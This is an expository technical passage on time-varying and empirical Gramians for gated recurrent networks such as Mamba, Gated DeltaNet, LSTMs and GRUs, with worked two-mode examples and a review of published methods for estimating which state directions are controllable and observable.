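Several steps together can do more than a single step. Nine Gated DeltaNet steps whose keys turn by 10 degrees each can carry a stored vector through 90 degrees and keep 87% of its length, if $\beta_t$ is close to 1 and there is no other decay. These steps also flatten the plane, so vectors that started in different directions end up on nearly the same line. Language modelling may not need true rotation. Siems and colleagues found that Complex KDA performed about as well as standard KDA on language modelling at 1.3 billion parameters, although it did better at tracking permutations on sequences longer than those in training.

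In a Mamba-2 head, the tokens between an edit and a later output scale the edit by a single decay factor within that layer, and the read map at the output determines which directions affect that output. In Gated DeltaNet, which directions survive also depends on the keys of the intervening tokens. As *SpectralShift* (2026) notes, transitions at different positions generally do not commute, so predicting what remains of an edit requires multiplying all the transitions in order.

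## How are Gramians defined when the dynamics change at every position?

In a fixed linear system, powers of one matrix $A$ propagate changes in the state, and the Gramians are sums over those powers. A gated network's Jacobians differ at each position, so a product of different matrices replaces each power. Each product is specific to one run of the network on one input. Sandberg (2002) explains in *Linear Time-Varying Systems* that linearising a nonlinear system along a moving trajectory gives a linear system whose coefficients vary with time, even if the nonlinear system does not. The approximation holds only near that trajectory.

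### Two sums along one trajectory

Let

$$\Phi(t,s) = A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}, \qquad \Phi(t,t) = I,$$

be the state-transition product, which turns a small change to the state at position $s$ into the resulting change at position $t$. With a horizon of $L$ positions, the two Gramians at position $t$ are

$$W_c(t) = \sum_{s=t-L+1}^{t} \Phi(t,s)\,B_sB_s^\top\,\Phi(t,s)^\top, \qquad W_o(t) = \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+L} \Phi(s,t)^\top C_s^\top C_s\,\Phi(s,t).$$

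The Gramians have the same meaning as in a fixed system, except that they apply to small changes around one run and count only the last $L$ inputs and the next $L$ outputs. The observability sum starts at $t+1$, which suits an edit made after the network has computed $y_t$. If the edit is made before that, the sum also needs the term $C_t^\top C_t$.

Neither sum requires multiplying out every product separately. Chahlaoui and Van Dooren, in *Model reduction of time-varying systems*, give a recursion for each Gramian, and with the indexing used here the recursions are

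$$W_c(t) = A_t\,W_c(t-1)\,A_t^\top + B_tB_t^\top, \qquad W_o(t) = A_{t+1}^\top\big(W_o(t+1) + C_{t+1}^\top C_{t+1}\big)A_{t+1}.$$

The controllability recursion starts from zero just before the first position in the window and runs forward. The observability recursion starts from zero at the last position and runs backward, like backpropagation.

The controllability Gramian at $t$ therefore depends only on inputs that the network has already read, whereas the observability Gramian depends on inputs that have not yet arrived. Someone who edits a state while a model is generating text can compute from the past tokens which directions the inputs could have driven, but has to assume a continuation, or average over several, to estimate which directions will affect the output.

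An LSTM layer with 1,024 units has a state of 2,048 numbers, so each full Gramian has about 4.2 million entries at every position. Chahlaoui and Van Dooren avoid storing the full matrix by keeping a thin matrix $S_t$ with $n$ columns such that $W_c(t)\approx S_tS_t^\top$. At each position they place $B_t$ beside $A_tS_{t-1}$, compute a singular value decomposition and keep the $n$ strongest directions. In a stable system, the errors from dropping the other directions decay along with the state, so they stay bounded. The method can still approximate the product $W_cW_o$ poorly, because a direction that is weak in one Gramian may be strong in the other. A second version of their algorithm therefore decomposes the thin matrices for both Gramians jointly.

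### Two modes and two tokens

Suppose a state has two modes, which are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.5 at every position whatever the token, so $A_t=\mathrm{diag}(0.9,\,0.5)$. Token P writes to and reads from only the first mode, so $B_t=C_t^\top=(1,0)^\top$ wherever P appears. Token Q writes to and reads from only the second, so $B_t=C_t^\top=(0,1)^\top$ wherever Q appears. The input is the size of the written signal, so the Gramian covers changes to that size but not the replacement of one token by another.

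Both Gramians stay diagonal. At each step, the controllability recursion multiplies the first diagonal entry by 0.81 and the second by 0.25, then adds 1 to the entry for the mode that the token writes to.

| Position | Diagonal of $W_c$ for PPPP | Diagonal of $W_c$ for PPQQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1.81, 0) | (1.81, 0) |
| 3 | (2.47, 0) | (1.47, 1) |
| 4 | (3.00, 0) | (1.19, 1.25) |

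After PPPP, no change to the past signals could have moved the second mode, but after PPQQ, the second mode is easier to move than the first. The leading controllable direction differs by 90 degrees between the two texts, although the weights and decay rates are the same.

The observability Gramian $W_o$ for the state after position 4 depends on the tokens that follow, even when the past and the state are the same. If the next two tokens are PP, the backward recursion gives 0.81 for the first mode at position 5 and $0.81\times(0.81+1)=1.47$ at position 4, so $W_o$ has diagonal (1.47, 0). If they are QQ, the second mode gets 0.25 at position 5 and $0.25\times(0.25+1)=0.31$ at position 4, so the diagonal is (0, 0.31). An edit of size 1 to the second mode changes the next two outputs by 0.5 and 0.25 under QQ but has no effect on them under PP.

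The Hankel singular values at position $t$ are also the singular values of the matrix that maps changes in past inputs to changes in future outputs, so they depend on both the past and the future.

| Past | If PP follows | If QQ follows |
|---|---|---|
| PPPP | (2.10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| PPQQ | (1.32, 0) | (0, 0.63) |

When QQ follows PPPP, both values are zero. The past signals drove only one mode and the later outputs depend only on the other, so changing those signals cannot affect the outputs, although editing the second mode directly still can.

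The example also shows that a small change in a decay factor can reverse the ranking of the modes. After PPQQ, the two entries of $W_c$ differ by only about 5%. Raising the first mode's decay factor from 0.90 to 0.91 increases its entry from 1.19 to 1.254, just above the second mode's 1.25, so the first mode becomes the leading direction.

### Longer horizons and the infinite limit

Lengthening the horizon adds only nonnegative terms, so no eigenvalue of either Gramian can shrink. The ranking of the modes can change, however, because distant positions contribute mostly through slowly decaying modes. After the text PPPPQQ, a horizon of four positions covers PPQQ and ranks the second mode first. A horizon of five adds one more P, which raises the first entry to 1.62 and reverses the ranking. The ranking can also reverse for observability. If QQP follows, a horizon of two gives (0, 0.31) and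 a horizon of three gives (0.53, 0.31). Two estimates of the subspace at one position can therefore disagree even if only their horizons differ.

The sums converge as the horizon grows if $B_t$ and $C_t$ stay bounded and the transition product shrinks exponentially, which means that

$$\lVert\Phi(t,s)\rVert \le m\,a^{\,t-s} \quad\text{for some } m>0 \text{ and } 0<a<1 .$$

The terms beyond horizon $L$ then add at most a fraction $a^{2L}$ of the bound on the whole sum. This fraction falls below 1% at a horizon of 22 positions when $a=0.9$ and 230 positions when $a=0.99$.

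It is not enough for each Jacobian to be stable by itself. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

have no eigenvalue other than 0.5, yet alternating between them multiplies some changes by about 4.5 every two positions. A Gramian that used either matrix alone would converge, while the Gramian of the alternating system can grow without limit.

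Diagonal layers such as Mamba-1 cannot grow in this way, but their memory can become arbitrarily long if the timesteps become small. For example, a mode with $A_i=-1$, write and read entries of 1, and an output gate fixed at 1 has an infinite-horizon controllability of 1.16 and an observability of 0.16 when the timestep is constant at 1. With a timestep of 0.01, these become 0.005 and 49.5, because each input changes the state very little but decays slowly. The Hankel singular value changes only from 0.43 to 0.50. If the timesteps shrink so fast that their sum over all future positions is finite, the mode never fully decays, and the infinite observability sum diverges if the read entry stays at 1.

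A condition that guarantees decay for every possible input has to cover every sequence of gate values. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, prove such a condition in continuous time. It requires a single quadratic measure of the state's size, $h^\top Q(t)h$, to shrink at a rate of at least $2\delta$ for every value the gates can take. If the eigenvalues of $Q(t)$ also stay between two positive numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$, a state with no further driving input decays at least as fast as $\sqrt{k_2/k_1}\,e^{-\delta t}$, regardless of the order of the gate values. The infinite-horizon Gramians need this exponential bound. The two matrices above don't meet the condition because no single quadratic measure shrinks under both.

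For the discrete recurrence in Mamba, Zubić and Scaramuzza derive a matrix inequality that can be checked at each token. In their main setting, which uses Euclidean length, satisfying it would make the squared length of an undriven state fall by at least 0.2% per step. At that rate, the part of the bound beyond the horizon drops below 1% only after about 2,300 positions, while their experiments used inputs of 672 steps.

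They then trained forecasting models with a Mamba branch and penalised violations of the inequality. Over 28 combinations of dataset and forecast length, the mean violation fell from 0.036 to 0.003 with almost no change in forecasting error. The largest violation fell only from 2.6 to 1.9, so the inequality still failed at some tokens. The state may still have decayed there, because the inequality also restricts how the layer's writes relate to its reads. For LSTMs and GRUs, one has to measure how fast a trained network forgets its initial state.

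Under one of Zubić and Scaramuzza's theorems, part of the unobservable subspace would be the same for every input. The theorem assumes that the layer never gives out more energy than it has stored or received, with the stored energy measured by the same quadratic function for every gate sequence. Any direction to which this function assigns zero energy must then be unobservable whatever the input. Zubić and Scaramuzza use the assumption to study the structure of such layers and do not claim that trained Mamba models satisfy it.

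### Frozen and averaged Gramians

The two-token example shows what is lost under two simpler methods. The first takes the Jacobians at one position, treats them as constant and computes the Gramians of the resulting fixed system. The second does this at many positions and averages the results. All entries below are diagonals of controllability Gramians with a horizon of four.

| Text | Time-varying Gramian | Frozen at the last token | Average of the four frozen Gramians |
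|---|---|---|---|
| PPPP | (3.00, 0) | (3.00, 0) | (3.00, 0) |
| PPQQ | (1.19, 1.25) | (0, 1.33) | (1.50, 0.66) |
| QQPP | (1.81, 0.08) | (3.00, 0) | (1.50, 0.66) |

Freezing the dynamics at the last token leaves out everything that earlier tokens wrote to the other mode. Averaging includes that mode but ignores the order of the tokens, so PPQQ and QQPP give the same result. For PPQQ, the average also ranks the modes in the wrong order. The frozen Gramian is accurate when the gates stay nearly constant for longer than the state's memory, as they do in PPPP.

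Averaging time-varying Gramians can also hide the leading direction, even when each Gramian is correct. An example from Shokoohi, Silverman and Van Dooren (1983), in *Linear Time-Variable Systems*, is a two-state system in continuous time, so its Gramians are integrals instead of sums. At every moment both Gramians have eigenvalues 20 and 1, but the eigenvectors rotate steadily. The average over a full turn is 10.5 times the identity matrix, which has no leading direction.

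This system has constant coefficients in coordinates that rotate with the eigenvectors. Shokoohi and colleagues reduced it to a single state in those coordinates and got a steady-state gain of 40, compared with 42.31 for the full system. A subspace can therefore move while the input–output relation stays the same. Principal angles between positions would show a large rotation here, but not whether the network's response to its inputs had changed.

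Some tasks require averaged Gramians, such as choosing which modes to delete before the text is known. But the average can be a poor guide. Bhattacharya ranked Mamba modes by Hankel singular values computed from Gramians averaged over calibration text, and pruning by this ranking gave higher perplexity than pruning by simple output energy.

### Balancing a system that changes

Balanced truncation extends to time-varying systems if the balanced basis can differ at each position. Let the columns of $T_t$ be that basis at position $t$, let $X_t$ hold the first $r$ of them, and let $Y_t^\top$ hold the first $r$ rows of $T_t^{-1}$. The reduced system then replaces $A_t$ with $Y_t^\top A_t X_{t-1}$. In a gated network, $T_t$ depends on later inputs through $W_o(t)$, so the reduction can't be computed until those inputs are known.

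Shokoohi and colleagues developed the method for systems that are uniformly controllable and observable. This means that, for some fixed window length, both Gramians exceed a fixed positive multiple of the identity at every moment. The two-token system fails this condition if runs of P can be arbitrarily long, because the second mode can then go unwritten and unread for longer than any fixed window. Even when the condition holds, the eigenvectors of the product of the Gramians can jump when two eigenvalues meet. Shokoohi and colleagues gave conditions on these crossings under which a smooth change of basis exists. Verriest and Kailath (1983) handled the special case where the coefficients are analytic functions of time.

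None of this early theory included an error bound for the reduced model. Sandberg and Rantzer (2004), in *Balanced Truncation of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, derived upper and lower bounds in both discrete and continuous time. If each discarded singular value $\sigma_i$ only rises or only falls over the interval, the output error is at most twice the sum of their largest values, times the size of the input. This is the familiar bound for fixed systems, with each $\sigma_i$ replaced by its maximum over time. The lower bound says that the worst-case error of any linear system with $r$ states is at least the $(r+1)$th singular value at every position.

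The upper bound becomes much weaker when a singular value rises and falls repeatedly, as it may in a network whose gates respond to each token. Each new peak multiplies the bound by the ratio of that peak to the trough before it. For a discarded value that swings between 1 and 0.5 and reaches eleven peaks, the bound is $2\times2^{10}=2{,}048$. Sandberg and Rantzer recommend splitting the interval into pieces and adding their bounds, which gives 22 if each piece contains one peak. This total grows in proportion to the number of peaks, so it is of little use for a long text.

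The method can still work well when a few directions dominate throughout. Sandberg and Rantzer linearised a model of a diesel exhaust catalyst along a trajectory with three pulses of added fuel, which gave a time-varying system with 24 states. One singular value dominated over the whole interval. A reduced model with one state closely reproduced the response to a step input, and a model with two states showed no visible error.

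These bounds apply to a linear system whose coefficients are known and do not depend on the signal. A Mamba layer is such a system when the text is fixed, so the bounds cover changes to the written signal $u_t$ alone, but not the replacement of a token. In a GRU or LSTM, they apply only to the linearised response. They also assume truncation in balanced coordinates, which, as Bhattacharya points out, differs from deleting modes directly from a Mamba layer.

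### Recent uses in neural networks

*Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (Islam and Bhadani, 2026) applies the time-varying Gramians to neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network computes the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver follows the state through time. The paper linearises the model along a chosen trajectory and tests whether each Gramian has full rank. The linearised system is controllable over the interval exactly when the controllability Gramian has full rank, and observable exactly when the observability Gramian does. For the nonlinear model, the paper describes full rank as a local, first-order indicator. Even if both Gramians have full rank along the trajectory, inputs may be unable to take the state from one stable region to another, and states in different regions may produce identical outputs.

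Their only test case was an electrical circuit with two state variables, for which both Gramians had full rank along the trajectories they checked. The circuit itself is linear and has fixed coefficients, so it could not show how the directions move. The training data came from a constant 1-volt input, so the data give no information about how the learned model should respond when the voltage changes.

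*Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow et al., 2025) covers a different case, where a researcher has recordings of a system but not its equations. Its method, JacobianODE, trains a network to output the Jacobian at any given state. Integrating the Jacobian along a path between two states gives the difference between their rates of change, so the learned Jacobians can predict the recorded trajectory. Training on prediction alone leaves the Jacobian poorly determined in directions away from the trajectory, so the training also requires the integral around any closed loop to be zero.

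Eisen and colleagues tested the method on a 128-unit recurrent network whose true Jacobians they could compute. The network received two colours and, after a delay, a cue indicating one of them, and then had to output that colour. The table gives the mean error of the estimated Jacobians, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries), at three levels of noise in the training data.

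| Method | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JacobianODE | 188.5 | 166.8 | 180.4 |
| Neural ODE | 294.0 | 294.4 | 294.3 |
| Weighted linear regression | 301.5 | 297.6 | 296.6 |

JacobianODE's error was 36 to 43% lower than the neural ODE's, although the two predicted trajectories about equally well. A model can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour and still poorly represent how the system responds to perturbations.

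The network had two areas of 64 units each, a "visual" area that received the input and a "cognitive" area that produced the answer. To measure how easily one area could drive the other, Eisen and colleagues computed controllability Gramians over ten time steps. They used the receiving area's Jacobian block for the transition product and the block that connects the two areas as the input Jacobian. This treats the driving area's activity as an input that can be set freely.

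The visual area could drive the cognitive area more easily than the reverse. The visual area's influence on the cognitive area was greatest at the start of the delay after the cue and fell towards the middle, while influence in the other direction peaked slightly later. Training strengthened control in both directions. These results came from Gramians computed with the true Jacobians, and Gramians computed with the estimated Jacobians reproduced all of them. Control through the visual area alone, using the estimated Jacobians, also steered the network to a chosen wrong answer almost as accurately as control using the true ones.

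This is direct evidence that controllability changes within a single trial, but it does not show that gates cause the change, because the network has none. Its state follows

$$\tau\,\dot h = -h + W_{hh}\,\phi(h) + W_{hi}\,u + b,$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed activation function, the exponential linear unit, and its slope is the only part of the Jacobian that varies with the state. The results also concern the trace and the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, which measure how much control there is and not which directions it favours. Eisen and colleagues advise caution in comparing individual time points, since the estimates are sensitive to errors in the dynamics within each area.

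A researcher who has a network's weights can compute its Jacobians exactly at every position, using either the formulas for GRUs, LSTMs and selective layers or automatic differentiation, instead of estimating them from recordings. The resulting Gramians are exact for small changes around the chosen run. Simulating responses to larger perturbations can show how far from that run the Gramians remain accurate.

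## How does the size of the perturbation change the estimate?

Gramians computed from Jacobians describe infinitesimal changes, but edits to a hidden state are seldom that small. Setting a cell to zero or adding a vector to the state can move a gate from nearly closed to nearly open, and a direction that looked unobservable may then dominate the output. Empirical Gramians use measured responses to perturbations of a chosen size instead of derivatives. Lall, Marsden and Glavaški introduced them in *Empirical Model Reduction of Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (1999) and developed the method in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction* (2002).

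### Building an empirical Gramian

Their observability Gramian was meant for a system at rest. For a network that is reading a text, the construction becomes:

1. Run the network on the text and record the state $h_t$ and the next $L$ outputs. This unperturbed run is the reference trajectory.
2. Choose the pushes. They combine the $N$ unit vectors $e_i$, a set of $q$ orthogonal matrices $Q_l$ that rotate or flip those vectors, and a set of $s$ sizes $c_m$. Using only $I$ and $-I$ as the matrices gives each unit vector both signs.
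3. For each combination, restart the network from $h_t + c_m Q_l e_i$, feed it the same tokens, and subtract the reference outputs from the new ones to get $\delta y^{ilm}_{t+k}$.
4. For each rotation and size, form the matrix $\Psi^{lm}$ with entries $\Psi^{lm}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\delta y^{ilm}_{t+k})^\top\, \delta y^{jlm}_{t+k}$.
5. Undo the rotation, divide by the squared size, and average:

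$$\widehat W_o(t) = \frac{1}{qs}\sum_{l=1}^{q}\sum_{m=1}^{s}\frac{1}{c_m^2}\,Q_l\,\Psi^{lm}\,Q_l^\top .$$

If the system is linear, the response to a perturbation is $\delta y^{ilm}_{t+k} = c_m\, C_{t+k}\,\Phi(t+k,t)\,Q_l e_i$. Then $\Psi^{lm} = c_m^2\, Q_l^\top W_o(t)\, Q_l$, so the sizes and rotations cancel and every term in the average equals the ordinary Gramian. *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (Haber, Molnar and Motter, 2017) proves this for fixed coefficients. A Mamba-1 channel with fixed inputs is linear in its state, so the estimate should be the same at every perturbation size, which is a useful check on the code.

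In a smooth nonlinear system, the response to a small perturbation is the derivative times the perturbation, plus terms that shrink faster. The empirical Gramian therefore approaches the linearised one as the perturbation shrinks to zero. *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (Powel and Morgansen, 2020) bounds the remaining gap for perturbations of $\pm\varepsilon$ along each axis. The leading term of the bound grows with $\varepsilon^2$ and with the third derivative of the output with respect to the initial state. For a simple model vehicle, the bound was 1.68, which was below the Gramian's smallest singular value of 2.44. The vehicle's state was therefore observable, but the error could be more than half of the estimate.

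Estimating the controllability Gramian involves perturbing the input and recording the state. Lall and colleagues apply one brief impulse and sum the squared state response over all later times. Condon and Ivanov (2006), in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems*, point out that this does not give the standard Gramian when the coefficients vary with time. In a system with fixed coefficients, there is no need to repeat the impulse at other times, because the response depends only on the time since the impulse. In a gated network, estimating $W_c(t)$ requires perturbing the input separately at each of the preceding $L$ positions and recording the state at $t$ each time.

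### A gate that opens under a large push

Suppose a state has two units, a gated unit that maps $h$ to $\sigma(4h-4)\,h$ and a plain unit that maps $h$ to $0.3h$. The outputs are the values of both units at the next position, and the reference state is zero. The gain of a unit is its response divided by the perturbation, and the Gramian's diagonal entries are the squared gains.

| Push | Gain of the gated unit | Gain of the plain unit | Leading direction |
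|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.018 | 0.30 | Plain |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | Plain |
| 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Gated |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Gated |

The leading direction turns by 90 degrees at a perturbation size near 0.79, although the weights, input and reference state do not change. The Jacobian at zero does not show this turn because it contains only the gate's value there, $\sigma(-4)=0.018$.

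Large pushes also last longer. A push of 2 to the gated unit is still at 1.20 after nine positions, then falls below 0.02 within three more. The same push to the plain unit shrinks to 0.00004 by the ninth position. A tiny push to the gated unit disappears almost at once, so the size of the push can determine whether the unit appears to have any memory.

The switching point depends on how the estimator treats signs, because a negative push closes the gate further.

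| Estimator | Push at which the leading direction switches |
|---|---|
| Positive pushes only | 0.79 |
| Both signs, squared separately and then averaged | 0.92 |
| Half the difference between the two responses, then squared | 1.10 |

Averaging over perturbation sizes can hide the switch in which unit has the larger entry. Haber and colleagues list 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as typical sizes. With positive perturbations, the plain unit leads clearly at 0.25 and 0.5, and the gated unit at 1. Averaged over all four sizes, however, the entries are nearly equal, at 0.085 for the gated unit and 0.090 for the plain one. Making all four perturbations 10% larger raises the gated unit's averaged entry to 0.123 and reverses the ranking.

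### Choices that change the answer

According to the *emgr* paper (Himpe, 2018), which describes an open-source toolbox for empirical Gramians, the original method subtracts each response's own average over time. In a stable system at rest, this average tends to zero over a long horizon, so subtracting it is harmless. In a gated network, subtracting it can remove the memory that the estimate is meant to measure. If a gate holds a change perfectly and the output shifts by the same amount at every position, subtracting the average removes the shift entirely. It also leaves in the output's ordinary variation from token to token. Subtracting the unperturbed run on the same tokens avoids both problems.

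A two-sided estimate takes the difference between the responses to $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, which cancels the second-order error. At a push of 0.01 in the example, the one-sided gain is 4% too high and the two-sided gain is 0.08% too high. Two-sided pushes are therefore better for approximating the Jacobian. At larger sizes, they average the different effects of the two signs, but someone who plans to add a vector in one direction needs the response to that sign alone.

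Pushing one unit at a time can miss the effect of a gate, because a gate multiplies units together. For example, if an output is the product $h_1h_2$ of two units that are both at zero, pushing either unit alone has no effect at any size, but pushing both by $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $\varepsilon^2$. Himpe's toolbox pushes one coordinate at a time, which Himpe describes as often sufficient in practice. Haber and colleagues also define a version that uses random rotations to push many coordinates at once.

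A large enough perturbation can put the network in a state that no input could produce. Van den Berg and Bosgra (2002), in *Generalized Empirical Gramians for Trajectory Relevant Nonlinear Model Reduction*, noticed that perturbing a chemical model could make a fraction negative or larger than one. An LSTM has a similar constraint. Its output state is $o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$ with each gate between 0 and 1, so a cell value of 0.5 allows output values only between 0 and 0.46. Changing the output state from 0.1 to −0.1 without changing the cell value creates an impossible pair. A response measured there describes what the weights would do, but it may have little bearing on the network's normal operation.

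Van den Berg and Bosgra instead took the perturbed states from simulated trajectories and solved for the Gramian by least squares. If the columns of $X$ are the pushes and the columns of $Y$ are the stacked output changes, then

$$\widehat W_o = (X^\dagger)^\top\, Y^\top Y\, X^\dagger,$$

where $X^\dagger$ is a right inverse of $X$. For a language model, the pushes could be differences between states from different sentences. The right inverse exists only if the pushes span the whole state space, and van den Berg and Bosgra had to add artificial ones because their system was almost uncontrollable. In their three-state reactor model, the largest observability entry came out 19% above its linearised value, while the diagonal controllability entries changed by less than 2%. The two Gramians can therefore differ in how much they depend on size.

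Very small perturbations can be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a state of 1 changes nothing and the estimator records no response. In 32-bit arithmetic, a perturbation of one millionth passed through a gain of 0.018 changes an output near 1 by less than its rounding error. Automatic differentiation has no step size, so it avoids the trade-off in choosing one.

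Condon and Ivanov's experiment shows that poorly chosen impulse sizes can give worse results than linearising. They studied a 30-node electrical circuit through a bilinear approximation, which contains products of the state and the input, much as a gate does. In such a system, the empirical controllability Gramian depends on the size of the impulse. When they reduced the model to three states, Gramians of the linear part alone gave an error of 0.026, while empirical Gramians using impulses from 0.1 to 5 in both signs gave 0.075. With a single size of 0.20 or 0.22, the reduced model was unstable.

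Their own alternative divides each response by its perturbation and averages the results before squaring. With one perturbation size and both signs, this is the two-sided difference. Its error was 0.000053, but they measured this error against the original circuit and the other errors against the approximation. They expect the method to work when the nonlinearity is mild, but a gate that swings from closed to open is not mildly nonlinear.

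### Testing whether the subspace holds still

A sweep over sizes can show how far a linearised estimate extends. The sizes should cover several orders of magnitude, for example from 0.01 to 3 times the standard deviation of the state on ordinary text. For each direction, the departure from proportionality is

$$p(\varepsilon) = \frac{\lVert \delta y(2\varepsilon) - 2\,\delta y(\varepsilon)\rVert}{\lVert 2\,\delta y(\varepsilon)\rVert},$$

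where $\delta y(\varepsilon)$ stacks the output changes over the horizon. It is zero at every size in a linear system. For the gated unit over one position, it is 4% at $\varepsilon=0.01$, 47% at 0.1 and 319% at 0.5. A second check pushes two directions together and compares the response with the sum of the separate responses, which catches products such as $h_1h_2$.

The subspace has to be tested separately, by computing the leading directions at each perturbation size, measuring their overlap with those from the Jacobian, and reporting the range of sizes over which the overlap stays high. A stable subspace does not mean that the Gramian predicts the size of the response. In the example, the leading direction does not move until the perturbation reaches 0.79, but by then the gated unit's gain has grown about seventeenfold. The comparison also has to use the same texts at every size, so that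 sampling error from the calibration data is not mistaken for an effect of perturbation size.

No one appears to have published such a sweep on a trained LSTM or GRU. Recent applications of Gramians to trained networks use derivatives to estimate observability. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) builds both Gramians from Jacobians at a single input, for a non-recurrent network. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) combines the covariance of hidden activations with the Jacobians of the output scores. Its controllability estimate therefore reflects the full spread of states on real data, while its observability estimate covers only tiny changes around each state. It is unknown how often trained gates produce a switch like the one in the example.

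### Definitions that include a finite size

Scherpen's energy functions, from 1993, cover perturbations of every size, so they don't require choosing one. The observability function $L_o(x)$ is half the total squared output that follows from the state $x$ with no input, and the controllability function $L_c(x)$ is half the smallest total squared input that brings the system from rest to $x$. In a linear system they equal $\tfrac12 x^\top W_o x$ and $\tfrac12 x^\top W_c^{-1}x$. In a nonlinear system they need not be quadratic, so a single matrix may not represent them. For the two-unit example over one position, $L_o$ is 0.002 for a push of 0.5 to the gated unit and 0.011 for the same push to the plain unit. For a push of 1, the values are 0.125 and 0.045. $L_o$ therefore shows that the plain unit has the larger effect on the output at 0.5 and the gated unit at 1, but it does not give one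 subspace for all sizes.

Evaluating $L_o$ at one state takes a single run of the network, but covering the state space with ten values per coordinate would require $10^N$ runs. $L_c$ is harder to compute because each target state requires a separate search for the lowest-energy input that reaches it. Himpe explains that the general solution requires nonlinear partial differential equations and is not feasible for large systems. The theory also assumes that the input enters the dynamics linearly, which holds for the written signal in a selective layer but not for a GRU or LSTM, where the input passes through the gates.

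Kashima (2016), in *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics*, found a less computationally intensive way to obtain a controllability Gramian. Kashima defines the Gramian as a weighted average of $xx^\top$. Each state $x$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-L_c(x)}$, where $L_c(x)$ is the input energy needed to reach $x$, so states that take the least energy to reach count most. For a linear system this gives the ordinary Gramian. Kashima then adds white noise of variance $T$ to the input and redefines $L_c(x)$ as the expected input energy needed to reach $x$ in the presence of that noise. When this energy is divided by $T$, the weights are exactly the probability density of the state that the noise alone produces. The Gramian is therefore the average of $xx^\top$ over many runs driven only by noise, and can be computed without solving a control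 problem.

Kashima simulated four coupled model neurons, with eight state variables in all, at noise amplitudes of 0.05 and 0.5, which serve here as the perturbation sizes. The neurons moved as two separate pairs under weak noise, but all four synchronised under strong noise. The published eigenvectors give an overlap of 0.50 between the two-dimensional leading subspaces at the two noise levels. One direction is shared almost exactly, and the other is turned by about 90 degrees.

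The result requires noise that enters through the same channel as the input, and dynamics that are linear in that input. A GRU with noisy word vectors meets the first condition but not the second. The covariance of its states would still show how far noise of that size spreads them, but it would no longer be an exact measure of input energy. Unless the noise-free state is subtracted, the leading direction at low noise is the state itself. Kashima used 1,000 runs for eight variables, and an LSTM with 2,048 state variables would need at least 2,048 runs for a covariance matrix of full rank. The method does not cover observability.

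### Which size is right?

In *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020), Himpe recommends perturbation sizes that reflect the system's operating region, which makes sense for a reduced model that has to work across that region. But according to Himpe's earlier paper, empirical Gramians give workable results only if the region contains a single steady state, and a network processing text has no steady state to return to. *Augmented State Feedback for Improving Observability of Linear Systems with Nonlinear Measurements* (2019) likewise requires perturbations small enough to keep the system within the equilibrium's region of attraction, the set of states from which it returns to that equilibrium.

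A Gramian is a quadratic form, so it assumes that doubling a perturbation doubles the response and that responses to separate perturbations add. Both assumptions hold exactly in the limit of small perturbations, which is one argument for using infinitesimal ones. In that limit, the estimate does not depend on the sizes, signs or rotations chosen. At finite sizes, the matrix still summarises the responses to the perturbations used to compute it, but may not predict the response to any other perturbation.

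The linearised Gramian also takes less computation. For an LSTM with 2,048 state variables, the empirical Gramian needs 24,576 runs to cover six perturbation sizes and both signs at one position, whereas the linearised Gramian needs one forward run and a backward recursion. When Haber and colleagues chose sensors for a combustion model, their Jacobian-based method was almost ten times faster than one method based on empirical Gramians and a hundred times faster than another.

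These arguments favour the Jacobian for describing the network around its ordinary run, but they do not show that an edit of a given size is harmless. A sensible way to check is to compute the linearised Gramian first and then apply pushes the size of the edit. These pushes have to include directions that the Gramian ranks last. In the two-unit example, rechecking only the leading direction would confirm the plain unit's gain of 0.3 but miss that a push of 2 opens the other unit's gate.

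## How much does context change the directions in trained LSTMs and GRUs?

Each ordinary word also moves the state by a finite amount, to a new operating point from which the network processes the next word. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) measured how much this changes the input Jacobian in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks are simple by current standards, which made it possible to trace the change to particular words and then remove it.

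### Words that change how the next word counts

Their main network was a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. It outputs a single score, $w^\top h + b$, which is positive for a favourable review. The same group had found earlier that such networks store the running score as a position along a line of approximate fixed points, or line attractor. Words like "good" and "awful" move the state in opposite directions along the line, and without input the state stays roughly where it is.

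The GRU used word order, although keeping a running score does not require it. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to a level close to that of a bag-of-words model that adds up one fixed score per word.

To find the words responsible, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from a point $h^*$ on the line, fed in one word to reach a state $h_{\text{mod}}$, and compared the input Jacobians at the two states:

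$$\Delta B = \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(h_{\text{mod}},0) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(h^*,0),$$

where $F$ is the GRU's update. They computed the Frobenius norm of $\Delta B$ for the 10,000 most common words. Most words barely changed the Jacobian, but a few changed it a great deal. Those above a threshold of 0.1 included "not", "never" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "worst". The threshold was arbitrary, but the results did not depend much on it.

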